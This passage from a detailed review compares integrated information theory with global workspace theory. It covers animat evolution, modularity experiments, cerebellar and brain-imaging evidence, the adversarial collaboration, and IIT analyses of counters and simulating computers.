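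Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 runs and found a looser relation between Φ and fitness. The correlation was 0.79 across runs, but within single runs it averaged 0.69 and varied widely. The more robust result was that animats at any given level of fitness had at least a minimum Φ, which rose with fitness. Above that minimum, Φ varied a great deal. A nearly optimal animat that the researchers designed themselves had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness.

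Joshi and colleagues point out that extra complexity did not reduce the animats' fitness, so selection would not have removed it. Some of the Φ that evolved may therefore have been unnecessary. But selection maintained Φ overall. In 64 runs, the researchers switched to choosing parents at random after 45,000 generations. Within another 1,000 generations, the highest fitness fell from 91% to 0.03%, and Φ fell from a high of 1.57 bits to values near 0.1.

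### Tasks that need more memory

*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) used the 2014 version of Φ and varied how much the animats had to remember. Blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and an animat had to catch some sizes and avoid others. It had two sensors with a gap between them, four hidden units and two motors. Since only a block at least three units wide could cover both sensors, an animat could sometimes tell a block of size 3 from a block of size 1 with a single sensor reading. Telling size 3 from size 4 required memory spanning several time steps. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 60,000 generations for each task.

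| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Mean final fitness | Mean correlation of Φ with fitness | Best fitness with Φ = 0 | Best fitness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 0.27 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0.50 | 90% | 98% |

Φ had little to do with success in the easiest task. Thirteen runs ended with perfect animats, and seven of these had a Φ of zero. In the second task, which needed more memory, six of the 22 perfect runs had a Φ of zero. In the hardest task, all eight runs that passed 90% fitness produced animats with a positive Φ. Albantakis and colleagues also repeated the easiest task with one sensor disabled, which made the animats rely more on memory. These animats evolved a higher Φ than those with both sensors. Disabling one motor had a similar effect.

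Albantakis and colleagues propose that integration helps because it lets a network do more with fewer units. A feed-forward network needs additional units to remember additional time steps, whereas a loop can hold information in existing units. Groups of units can also perform functions that no member performs alone. These advantages matter because the simulated networks had only four hidden units. Given unlimited units and time, a network with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of the tasks, so the advantage of integration depends on the scarcity of units as much as on the task.

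The paper calls brains with a Φ of zero "modular", though the word usually refers to causal modules. These brains were feed-forward, except that some units fed back to themselves. The experiment therefore compared brains with and without loops between units. It did not test causal modules, and four hidden units leave little room for them. The units were deterministic, so under the 2026 revision even the integrated brains would have a φs of zero.

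*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) reports that a simpler proxy for integration rose almost equally during evolution in animat brains and in ordinary artificial neural networks, so the rise is not limited to these logic networks. However, the proxy divides the network into single units, so it has the same weakness as the measure Arsiwalla and Verschure used.

### Better sensors and no integration

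High fitness with a Φ of zero also occurs on harder tasks. In *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) evolved animats that earned points for passing through a gate between two rooms and lost points for colliding with one another. Each set-up had 30 runs of 10,000 generations. The standard animat had four memory units, two motors whose states it could read, and two forward-facing sensors, one for walls and one for other animats. It shared the rooms with 35 copies of itself.

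Average Φ was highest in groups of medium or varying size. Most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant, but animats that evolved alone had a clearly lower Φ than those in the 36-animat or varying groups. The solitary animats also had the highest fitness, because they had no other animats to collide with. A simple environment can therefore produce animats with high fitness and low Φ, so fitness comparisons across environments are a poor guide to integration.

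Fischer and colleagues gave some animats sensors on three sides. These animats scored higher than the standard ones and coped better when the group size changed, but most had a Φ of zero. They could sense directly what the standard animats had to work out from memory. Animats with a single sensor had low fitness and low Φ. A moderate shortage of information may favour integration, but animats with too little information failed to evolve a working brain.

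### A price on connections

The animat experiments placed no penalty on connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested the effect of adding one. Their networks received patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" and had to detect whether the left and right halves both contained an object. A network can process each half separately and then combine the results, so the task suits a modular design.

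Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials with selection for performance alone and 50 with selection for both performance and low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection cost affected only about a quarter of the selection decisions. Each trial had a population of 1,000 and lasted 25,000 generations.

Modularity was measured with Q, a standard index based on the difference between the number of connections inside modules and the number expected by chance. Q uses the division into modules that makes this difference largest.

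| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when an object on either side was enough | 65 | 3 |

A separate search found networks that performed perfectly at many levels of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone did not produce modules. The high-performing networks with the shortest connections were modular, so penalizing connection length pushed evolution towards them. Penalizing the number of connections instead had a similar effect. The penalty also increased modularity, though by less, on a task that required combining information from all the pixels. In later simulations, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that a penalty on connections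 also produced modules made of smaller modules. Without the penalty, networks did not evolve this hierarchy even when the task was hierarchical.

None of these results shows that a connection cost lowers integrated information. Q depends only on which units are connected, not on how much a cut would change the system. Clune and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a connection cost favours modules, but all the networks they evolved were feed-forward, so φs is zero for every one of them, modular or not, and could not have fallen.

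### Different scarcities, different architectures

The two lines of work don't contradict each other, because different resources were scarce in each. The animats had few hidden units but could be wired freely, so they benefited from reusing the same units. The retina networks also had a limited number of units, but the rules banned loops, so they could not store information by passing it around a circuit. The task also didn't require this, because all the relevant information was on the retina at once.

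A brain short of both units and wiring might evolve loops but keep most of them local, which would produce recurrent modules with a few links between them. Whether such a brain forms one complex would depend on how much the links affect the units they reach, as in the earlier example of two five-unit modules.

Pressure to limit wiring does not have to break up a complex either. If the units of Mayeux's sparse ring sit in a circle, all the connections are short, yet the whole ring is one complex under the 2023 formula. This shows only that such a ring is possible, and no experiment has shown that selection for a task would produce one.

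Both camps also say that their architecture adapts better to change. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) added blocks of new sizes to a falling-block task that animats had already mastered. When the new rules were congruent with the old ones, animats with positive Φ lost less fitness at first, recovered faster and were still fitter 30,000 generations later. They also tested neutral changes and reversals of the rules, but report this advantage only for congruent changes.

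One possible reason for the advantage is that there were more integrated solutions. Among the animats that performed the easiest task in the 2014 study perfectly, those with positive Φ had 341 different state-transition tables, while those with zero Φ had 60. Mutations could therefore change an integrated brain more often without harming it.

In the retina experiment, by contrast, modules helped because the new task contained the same two subproblems as the old one, so a network could keep its modules and change only how it combined their outputs. Clune and colleagues compared feed-forward networks with one another, while Albantakis and Tononi compared brains with loops to brains without them. Neither experiment compared modular and non-modular recurrent brains, the comparison relevant to a workspace.

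### Measuring both in the same networks

A direct test would be to evolve recurrent networks with a limit on units and a penalty on wiring, then calculate both Q and φs for each. Non-exhaustive literature searches found no study that had measured graph modularity and integrated information in the same evolved or trained networks. Recent studies have measured integrated information alone, and their results complicate the idea that it rises with performance.

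Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to drive around a track without touching the walls. Each agent learned an internal model of its surroundings with two, three or four on-or-off units, and each size was tested with 1,000 agents. In the agents with four units, better predictions correlated with higher values of a simple measure of information flow between units. The link to IIT 4.0's measures was much weaker. The correlation between Φ and the agent's surprise at an observation was between 0 and −0.2, and for φs it was about zero. Better prediction did not reliably mean better driving. The study did not compare modular and non-modular wiring, because every unit could depend on all the others.

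*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports a similar separation in cultured cortical neurons that learned to distinguish hidden sources of stimulation. A measure inspired by IIT tracked how much the networks were updating their beliefs but did not directly reflect their performance. The paper speculates that integration rises during learning and then falls. If so, the rise in Φ during animat evolution might be only the first part of such a curve.

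The small size of the networks is the main obstacle to a better test. Exact calculations in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) still use networks of four and five units, which can hardly contain two modules with any internal structure. Fischer and colleagues evolved animats with eight memory units, twice the usual number, and these had about the same fitness as the standard animats. If integration helps because units are scarce, the larger brains should have been under less pressure to integrate. Fischer and colleagues could not check this because calculating Φ for brains with more than ten units took too much computation.

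## Evidence from the human brain

The human brain, the one system that everyone agrees is conscious, has both specialised regions and dense interaction between them. Tononi argued in 2004 that the thalamocortical system (the cerebral cortex and the thalamus beneath it) combines the two. Damage to a single cortical area can remove the experience of colour or of faces and leave other experience intact, so the areas have different functions. Complete loss of consciousness usually results from damage to many areas or to their ability to work together. Functional modules and strong interaction can therefore coexist in a conscious brain. It is harder to establish whether they form a single complex, because nobody can calculate φs for a brain.

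### The cerebellum

The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out in *Consciousness* that people who lose part or nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but don't complain of losing consciousness. The number of neurons alone therefore can't explain why the cortex matters so much more for consciousness.

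IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of causal modules. Tononi cites evidence that patches of cerebellar cortex tend to become active independently, with little interaction between distant patches. Such wiring should produce many small complexes with low Φ, as in the modular toy networks. It would also help the cerebellum run learned routines quickly, without interference from other processes.

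The cerebellum provides the best-known argument from a real brain that modularity lowers integrated information. Its anatomy makes a low φs for the whole cerebellum plausible, though nobody has calculated it. It is less clear that low φs explains why the cerebellum contributes so little to experience, because the cerebellum also lacks features that are essential according to other theories.

One of these is self-sustaining activity. *Specific mechanisms linking network information processing to the generation of qualia* (2025) attributes consciousness to the kind of local feedback common in the cortex. Feedback in cerebellar circuits is only inhibitory, so they can't sustain a response after the input ends. A workspace theorist could instead treat the cerebellum as a set of unconscious specialists, since Dehaene and colleagues place the workspace's long-range neurons in the cortex. A higher-order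 theorist could say that no monitor represents the cerebellum's states in the required way.

Cerullo (2015) makes a more general objection in *The Problem with Phi*. He invents a rival theory, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, to show that a theory based on an arbitrary property of networks could predict the facts about the cerebellum just as well. If almost any theory that favours the cortex's wiring can make this prediction, the prediction's success is weak support for IIT.

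Comparing the cortex with the cerebellum can't show whether excitatory feedback or long-range interaction matters, because the cortex has both and the cerebellum has neither. Two other kinds of tissue would help to separate IIT's explanation from the one based on feedback. In IIT, inhibition counts as causal power, as excitation does, so patches joined by strong inhibitory loops could have a high φs without being able to sustain activity. Isolated patches with excitatory feedback would be able to sustain activity but have a low φs.

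*Carving Nature at Its Joints* objects that the cerebellum has too many connections with the cortex for IIT to exclude it from the conscious part of the brain. But in IIT, a region can be connected to a complex without belonging to it. In Tononi's 2004 simulations, loops that left the main complex and returned to it stayed outside it, and he suggested that the loops between cortex and cerebellum work the same way.

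The same paper quotes a more awkward passage from 2023, in which Tononi and colleagues allow that groups of neurons in the cerebellum may form small complexes of their own, which they call "ontological dust". So IIT claims that the cerebellum adds nothing to the person's experience, not that it has no experience at all. Patients' reports are evidence that it adds nothing to theirs, but can't test whether it has any of its own.

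Brain scans also show that cerebellar activity changes with consciousness. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* reports that the information the cerebellum carries about a stimulus varies with sedation, though in a more complicated way than in the cortex. *The complexity of the stream of consciousness* also found some consciousness-related variation in cerebellar activity. But the cerebellum receives signals from the cortex, so these changes may result from changes in the cortex. People born without a cerebellum provide better evidence on whether consciousness requires one.

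### A workspace defined by synergy

Unlike the cerebellum, which has modules without much integration, the cortex may show how the two can work together. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2023), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues looked for a workspace in brain scans by examining what kind of information different regions share.

They distinguish redundant information, which either of two sources provides alone, from synergistic information, which requires both. Their example is a person's two eyes. Someone who closes one eye still sees most of the scene, because that information is redundant, but loses the synergistic information about depth that comes from comparing the two images.

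In the brain, the sources are the past activity of two regions and the target is their future activity. Information is redundant if each region's past predicts that future equally well, and synergistic if the two pasts predict more together than separately. Luppi and colleagues measured both kinds for every pair among 454 regions, about 103,000 pairs. They scanned people at rest using functional MRI, which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen.

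The scans came from three groups:

| Group | Number of people | Use in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers from the Human Connectome Project | 100 | Locating the workspace |
| Healthy volunteers given the anaesthetic propofol | 15 (16 in the methods section) | Comparing scans before, during and after anaesthesia |
| Patients with chronic disorders of consciousness after brain injury | 22 | Comparison with awake volunteers |

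Luppi and colleagues defined the workspace as the regions whose interactions were high in synergy relative to redundancy. They divided the brain into seven well-known networks and a module for subcortical structures, and calculated how evenly each workspace region spread its interactions across these modules. They called regions "gateways", which they think gather information from many modules, if they ranked higher for the spread of their synergistic interactions than for the spread of their redundant ones. They called regions with the opposite pattern "broadcasters", because a broadcast gives many modules copies of the same information.

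Most gateways were in the default mode network, which includes the precuneus and posterior cingulate towards the back of the brain, the inferior parietal cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. Most broadcasters were in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, where workspace theorists would expect them.

The method does not measure the direction of information flow, although the labels suggest that information enters the workspace through gateways and leaves through broadcasters. A region that shares redundant information with many modules might be sending it to them, receiving it from them, or getting it from the same source as they do. The results show two kinds of hub, but their roles in a workspace are an interpretation.

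### What changes when consciousness is lost

Luppi and colleagues next tested whether integration within this workspace falls when people lose consciousness. The volunteers received propofol until they stopped responding to speech and only physical stimulation could rouse them. For each pair of regions, X and Y, the researchers calculated a revised version of whole-minus-sum Φ, which they call ΦR:

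ΦR = I(X and Y now; X and Y next) − I(X now; X next) − I(Y now; Y next) + R

Each I is the information a present state provides about a future one. The last term, R, is the redundant information that persists over time, and adding it corrects for double counting. Suppose X and Y are always in the same state and each carries one bit about its own future. Together they still carry only one bit, so the original measure gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding the one redundant bit gives zero, which makes more sense for two regions that add no information when combined.

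The researchers looked for links that weakened under anaesthesia and in the patients, and that recovered when the volunteers woke up. Almost all the regions with a consistent drop in ΦR belonged to the workspace, specifically the default mode network. The weakened links ran between gateways, and many connected the front and back of the brain. Some links involving the lateral prefrontal cortex became stronger, but no region showed an increase under every method of analysis. The decreases in the medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate and precuneus were more reliable.

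The result depended on the choice of measure. With the original whole-minus-sum Φ, the only changes common to anaesthesia and brain injury were increases. Luppi and colleagues take this as evidence that the revised measure works better. But their argument assumes that integration should fall when consciousness is lost, so the same scans can't also be independent evidence for that assumption.

Scanning the volunteers at rest may also have affected the result. The default mode network is especially active at rest, and the executive network might have had a larger role during a task. Luppi and colleagues also note that people report dreaming in up to 27% of cases of anaesthesia, so some of the volunteers may have been conscious but disconnected from their surroundings.

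The journal *eLife* called the evidence convincing but noted that it relied on a single analysis tool. In the public reviews of Luppi's first version, one reviewer doubted that functional MRI was suitable for studying how the brain processes information, because each signal reduces the activity of millions of neurons to one number. The same reviewer thought the paper treated synergy almost as a cause of consciousness. Luppi and colleagues replied that they meant synergy and ΦR only as indicators whose relation to consciousness might point to the underlying mechanism.

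Another reviewer objected to describing interactions between pairs as "high-order". The term "synergistic core" suggests many regions acting together, which a pairwise analysis can't show. A third reviewer asked whether a different division into modules would change the results. The published version reports that the regions' spread across the original modules correlated significantly with their spread across modules that an algorithm found in the data. This partly answers the third reviewer's concern, but the analysis remained pairwise.

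In a review of such measures, Rebbin (2025) warns that functional interpretations of synergy and redundancy often go beyond what the arguments for them support. Rebbin still supports the general idea, arguing that layers of synergistic integration and redundant broadcasting can balance the needs of computation and communication.

### Why ΦR is not φs

Luppi and colleagues present their work as a step towards reconciling IIT with workspace theory, but they say that ΦR does not measure the integrated information of the whole brain. ΦR applies to one pair of regions at a time, and a pair can be divided in only one way, whereas φs depends on the weakest cut through the whole system. If many pairs within each half of the brain had high ΦR but no signals passed between the halves, the average across pairs could still be high, while φs for the whole brain would be zero.

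ΦR also uses recordings of undisturbed activity, as most proxy measures do. It can be positive for a one-way connection. If X is random and Y copies it one step later, the pair has a ΦR of 1 bit but a φs of zero. ΦR builds on the 2008 version of IIT and has no exclusion rule, so it can't show whether the workspace regions form a complex, or whether that complex includes the modules.

The proposed architecture may even be a problem for IIT, because sending every module the same message could lower φs if the modules all responded in the same way, as in the star-shaped network with one hub. The scans can't show whether the brain's modules respond differently enough to avoid this. The study is good evidence that links between some hubs weaken in two kinds of unconsciousness. It supports both theories' emphasis on integration but doesn't show that a workspace and its modules are one conscious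 system.

### Driving while listening

Anaesthesia and injury change the whole brain, but an ordinary task may also temporarily separate parts of it. In *Functional split brain in a driving/listening paradigm*, Sasai, Boly and colleagues (2016) scanned 13 men as they drove in a simulator. The men listened to a GPS voice giving directions they needed in one condition, and to a radio show unrelated to driving in the other.

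Both conditions activated one network for driving and another for listening. Sasai and colleagues tested whether a joint model of the two networks predicted their activity better than separate models did. The joint model was considerably better when the driver needed the GPS voice. It was no better with the radio show, so this measure of integration was zero in that condition. A second measure, based on coordinated changes in patterns of activity, was also lower with the radio show.

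The men performed equally well in the two conditions, according to the review *Neural Correlates of Simulated Driving While Performing a Secondary Task*, so the separation did not come from a failure to keep driving. The UW-Madison press release *Your brain while driving* adds that the networks were more integrated at rest than during the task. The brain may therefore actively separate the networks, rather than just leave them unconnected when they have nothing to exchange.

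The brain's wiring can't have changed much between one drive and the next, so the study is evidence that a brain can join or separate functional modules as a task requires, without permanent divisions between them. This matters for the apparent conflict between the theories because a fixed map of connections may not show how modular a brain is at a given moment.

φs could still be above zero when this measure is zero, because the measure uses only the activity recorded during the scan. A connection that carries no useful signal during a dull stretch of road may still be able to carry an urgent one. The complex itself would split only if the connections became ineffective, as in Tononi's simulation where the auditory group stopped responding. The small sample and the slowness of functional MRI are also reasons for caution.

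Tononi suggests three possibilities. The drivers may have had one stream of consciousness that mostly followed the radio, with little attention to the road. Driving may have become unconscious, or there may have been two separate streams in the same brain. Neuroskeptic (2016), in *Do We All Have Split Brains?*, adds that a region outside both networks, such as the prefrontal cortex or the precuneus, might have combined their contents. The drivers could then have had a unified experience even though the two specialist networks were separate, as a workspace theorist would expect.

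Split-brain surgery, which disconnects the hemispheres, provides a more drastic comparison. Tononi's model predicts that cutting all the links between the hemispheres leaves two complexes, and he cites studies that found a separate consciousness in each hemisphere. But Pinto and colleagues, in *Split brain*, found that patients could recognise objects anywhere in their visual field and respond with either hand or in words. They concluded that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers. If that is right, either the remaining connections below the cortex are enough to preserve one complex or IIT's prediction is wrong. In both cases, measuring a separation between two networks does not establish that there are two subjects.

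Cutting only some of the fibres between the hemispheres has surprisingly little effect. Fernandez, in a report for the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes patients who kept some of these fibres and performed as well as healthy people. A few remaining fibres can therefore support extensive cooperation between two large modules. This fits the earlier point that a narrow connection need not be weak, although normal performance does not show that φs stayed the same.

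### Testing the two theories against each other

In the studies so far, one research group usually chose the measure and interpreted the result. But for *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), proponents of both theories, including Tononi and Dehaene, agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before seeing the results. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

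The experiment, which appeared in *Nature*, involved 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields produced by brain activity with precise timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. The images also differed in identity and orientation.

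The researchers focused on images that were irrelevant to the participant's current task, to separate seeing an image from deciding what to do about it. They tested three sets of predictions.

| Subject of the prediction | IIT | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the content | Best decoded from the back of the cortex | Also present in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both; orientation reliable only at the back |
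| Activity over time | Lasts as long as the experience | Prefrontal bursts when an image appears and disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; prefrontal bursts only at the start |
| Links between areas | Lasting synchrony among visual areas | Brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas | Neither on the planned measure; brief links of both kinds on another |

Decoding means training a program to use recorded brain activity to identify what a person saw. With data from electrodes inside the skull, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and about 70% using prefrontal activity. It could also identify which way a face was pointing from the electrodes at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones. With magnetoencephalography, prefrontal accuracy for orientation was 35%, barely above the 33% expected by chance,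 and some of that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back did not improve decoding. This result agrees with IIT, but also with workspace theory, in which prefrontal neurons broadcast content that other areas supply.

The results for duration were harder for workspace theory to explain. The theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appears and another when it disappears, because the workspace should also update when the person's experience changes to a blank screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. A lack of sensitivity is unlikely to explain this, since the same analysis found the pattern in visual areas and the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images first appeared. The prefrontal recordings also contained no detectable information about which particular face or object the person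 was seeing.

IIT passed the agreed test for duration, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the image was visible. Information about category and object identity lasted, but information about face orientation faded after about half a second. Participants presumably continued to see which way a face was pointing, so proponents of IIT have to explain what maintained that part of the experience.

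IIT failed most clearly on links between visual areas. Its proponents had predicted lasting high-frequency synchrony between areas that process simple features and areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers found only brief, low-frequency synchrony, most of which they could attribute to the areas responding to the same image. A further analysis, which tracked whether signal strengths rose and fell together, found brief links between visual areas and also the links with the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory predicted. This analysis counts for less than the planned test because it was exploratory.

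### How each side can respond

Ferrante and colleagues did not declare either theory the winner, and proponents of each wrote their own interpretations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that neither theory's central prediction was fully supported, and argues that the measurements are the larger problem.

Supporters of IIT can point out that the connectivity analysis used only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues accept that this may have hidden some synchrony, but note that their study tested the prediction under the best conditions so far. IIT's proponents also can't easily call the prediction irrelevant, because they agreed to it beforehand.

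A workspace theorist could suggest that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some contents, such as categories, while details stay in visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues raise this possibility but note that it would require the prefrontal cortex to have a narrower role in consciousness. The missing burst when an image disappears would still need an explanation.

More generally, either side could keep the core of its theory and change its account of where in the brain the theory applies. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose to test locations and timing because integrated information and the workspace itself are much harder to test directly.

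The experiment therefore tested where and when certain kinds of activity occur, not whether modularity lowers φs. No one calculated φs, changed how modular the brain was, or compared the integration of the visual areas with that of the whole cortex, so the question about modularity would have remained open even if all of IIT's predictions had succeeded. Even the failed prediction about synchrony is only indirect evidence about φs, because two areas can affect each other without their signals staying synchronised.

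### Whether the complex and the workspace are the same tissue

The dispute over location also bears on that question. IIT's proponents expect the main complex to lie mostly in a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, spanning parts of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, where they believe the wiring resembles a dense lattice. Workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, along with parietal and higher sensory areas. So the theories overlap in some regions and disagree most about the prefrontal hubs.

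IIT's argument for excluding much of the prefrontal cortex resembles its argument about the cerebellum. In 2004, Tononi left open whether much of the prefrontal cortex was organised like an output pathway. The 2023 passage about "ontological dust" also mentions partly segregated loops in prefrontal areas. On this view, the prefrontal cortex contains too many causal modules to join the main complex, however important its functions are. Measurements of how strongly prefrontal neurons affect one another and the back of the cortex could support or undermine this claim about wiring.

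Evidence from activity alone is mixed. Tononi and Koch argue that people can be conscious without frontal involvement, and that some frontal signals reflect reporting an experience rather than having it. The poor decoding of orientation and identity from the prefrontal cortex fits this view. But the prefrontal cortex carried information about categories even when they were irrelevant to the task, and Luppi and colleagues found weakened links to the medial prefrontal cortex in unconscious people. The gateways in Luppi and colleagues' study lie at both the front and the back of the brain, so the results don't support a simple division between front and back.

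If the complex and the workspace were the same tissue, the brain would prove that one physical system can be both highly integrated and a functioning workspace. If they only partly overlapped, a region such as the parietal cortex might belong to both, while prefrontal hubs outside the complex broadcast and control information. If they did not overlap, the brain would have both architectures side by side, which would show that they can cooperate in one brain but not that a single set of units can satisfy both theories.

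The theories also make different predictions about what happens if the hubs stop working. If the prefrontal hubs lie outside the complex, IIT implies that a person could lose them and still have much the same experience, as long as the complex worked normally. The person might be unable to describe that experience or use it to plan. Workspace theory implies that contents that no longer reach the workspace are no longer conscious. The person's silence would fit both theories, because the damage would prevent them from reporting an experience even if they still had one.

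*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out the next joint test, on monkeys and mice, and its authors again include proponents of both theories. Ferrante and colleagues expect animal work to provide recordings from single neurons, which their own study lacked. Such recordings could show in finer detail how prefrontal and visual neurons interact, but an animal can't describe what it experiences when the two groups of neurons respond differently.

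## Machines with the same function and different wiring

Researchers can change an artificial network's wiring while keeping its function fixed, which nobody can do with a person's brain. IIT's proponents have done this with a simple counter and a small computer. In both cases, systems that behaved identically had very different amounts of integrated information.

### Three coin counters

Albantakis and colleagues compared three networks that could each control the gate of a tollbooth. The input turns on when a driver inserts a valid coin, and the output turns on after every eighth coin. Each network has three internal units and therefore eight internal states, which it passes through in a fixed cycle. Each coin advances the network by one state, and without a coin its state doesn't change.

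The networks therefore match in more than their outward behaviour. If their internal states are labelled 0 to 7, the same diagram shows how the states follow one another in all three. The networks differ in which pattern of on and off units corresponds to each label. All three begin with 000, 100 and 010. The other five patterns can follow in 120 different orders, and each order requires different rules for the units.

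The table gives the results for the state 100, with a descriptive name for each network.

| Counter | φs of the three units (ibits) | Complexes | Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 2 | One, with six distinctions and many relations | 21.01 |
| Sparse | 2 | One, with fewer distinctions and relations | 3.64 |
| One-way | 0 | Three | Low for each |

An ordinary binary counter is a network that counts without being integrated. Let unit A be the ones digit, B the twos and C the fours. With every coin, A flips, B flips if A was on, and C flips if A and B were both on. Starting with all three off, this gives 000, 100 and 010, as in the tollbooth networks. Signals run from A to B and from both of these to C, but never back, so φs for the three units is zero. The counter still works because each unit stores its own digit and the higher digits depend on the lower ones. The one-way counter is not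 integrated either, since its unit A affects B and C but neither of them affects A.

The rich and sparse counters have the same φs, but one has nearly six times the Φ of the other. A complete description of how a system moves between its global states therefore doesn't determine whether it is one complex or how much structure the complex has.

The counters differ only in which pattern of units stands for each stage of the count. A critic could use this against IIT, since the choice of code may look arbitrary. The choice does have physical consequences, because switching B or C by hand could change what A does next in the rich counter but never in the one-way counter. Critics and defenders of IIT can agree on that and still disagree about whether it matters to experience.

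These values also depend on the 2023 formula. The counters are deterministic, so the 2026 revision gives all three a φs of zero. Making the units noisy could give the rich and sparse counters some φs again, but the revision's cap would keep it below the original 2 ibits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* gives a maximum of 1.21 bits for any system of four units, and applying the cap in the same way to three units gives a maximum of 1 bit. The one-way counter would stay at zero however noisy its units were.

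(The values in the table are from the journal version of the IIT 4.0 paper. That version also gives the six-unit specialised lattice a Φ of 11,452 ibits, compared with 6,747 in the earlier version.)

### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) made a similar comparison in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* with a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory. The computer simulated a target system of four on-or-off units, P, Q, R and S, which affect one another deterministically.

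*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the computer, which has 117 units of the same simple kind. Four data registers hold the current simulated states of P, Q, R and S. Other registers hold the program, a table of the target's next state for each present state. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several inputs, uses the current state to find the right entry. Buffer units then hold that entry until a clock lets the data registers take it. The computer needs eight updates to simulate one step of the target, but it reproduces the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

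The four target units form a single complex with a Φ of 391.25 ibits, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The target's Φ is at least 65 times that of any complex in the computer, even though the computer has 29 times as many units.

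Findlay and his co-authors then changed the target to four units that followed Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new target had a very different causal structure from the old one. The computer needed only a new program to simulate it, and the computer's own complexes remained small and simple.

The target is deterministic, like the coin counters, so its high score depends on the 2023 formula. Marshall and colleagues now propose adding noise to both the target and the simulating machine in future comparisons. The study shows that the two systems have different causal structures, but the size of the difference under the current measure will remain unknown until someone runs a comparison with added noise.

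### Why changing the program does so little

The parts other than the clock form many small complexes, which is stronger evidence than the φs of zero for the whole computer. A clock usually sends timing signals to the rest of a computer and receives none back, so any set that includes the clock and the parts it drives has a φs of zero. Those other parts could still have formed one large complex.

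Two features of the design help to explain this. The program affects what the data registers do, but if the computer only reads the program and never rewrites it, the registers have no effect on the program. While the data registers wait for the clock, each keeps its own value, so it affects its own next state but not those of its neighbours.

The multiplexer is a bottleneck for influence in both directions. In one that uses four address signals to select one of 16 stored bits, changing any of the 15 unselected bits has no effect on the output. When the output is on, about half a million input patterns could have produced it, so by the 2023 formula the output specifies only about 0.000002 ibits about any one of them. This is an extreme case of the redundant convergence that lowers φs in networks with a single hub.

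A program is physically a pattern of units that are on or off. Loading a new one changes the hardware's state but not its connections. State matters in IIT, so a new program could change the size of some complexes. But it can't add inputs to the clock or create a route between the registers that bypasses the multiplexer. Marshall and colleagues report that the computer broke up in the same way across its states.

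They also argue that a larger computer of this design could simulate any target, however complex, and would still break up. This is a reasonable inference, since adding memory would not remove the clock or the bottleneck. It is less certain for a modern processor, which has many cores and many feedback circuits, and nobody has calculated φs for one.

Chandaria and colleagues make a similar argument about graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models. A language model's attention mechanism lets each part of a text affect how the model processes other parts, so the algorithm contains many dependencies. On the chip, however, a control circuit moves data between memory and processors on a fixed schedule, and the transistors that compute one part of attention do not directly affect those that compute another. A high φs for the chip is therefore unlikely, but this conclusion too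 is inferred from the design, not calculated.

### Could the registers count as the units?

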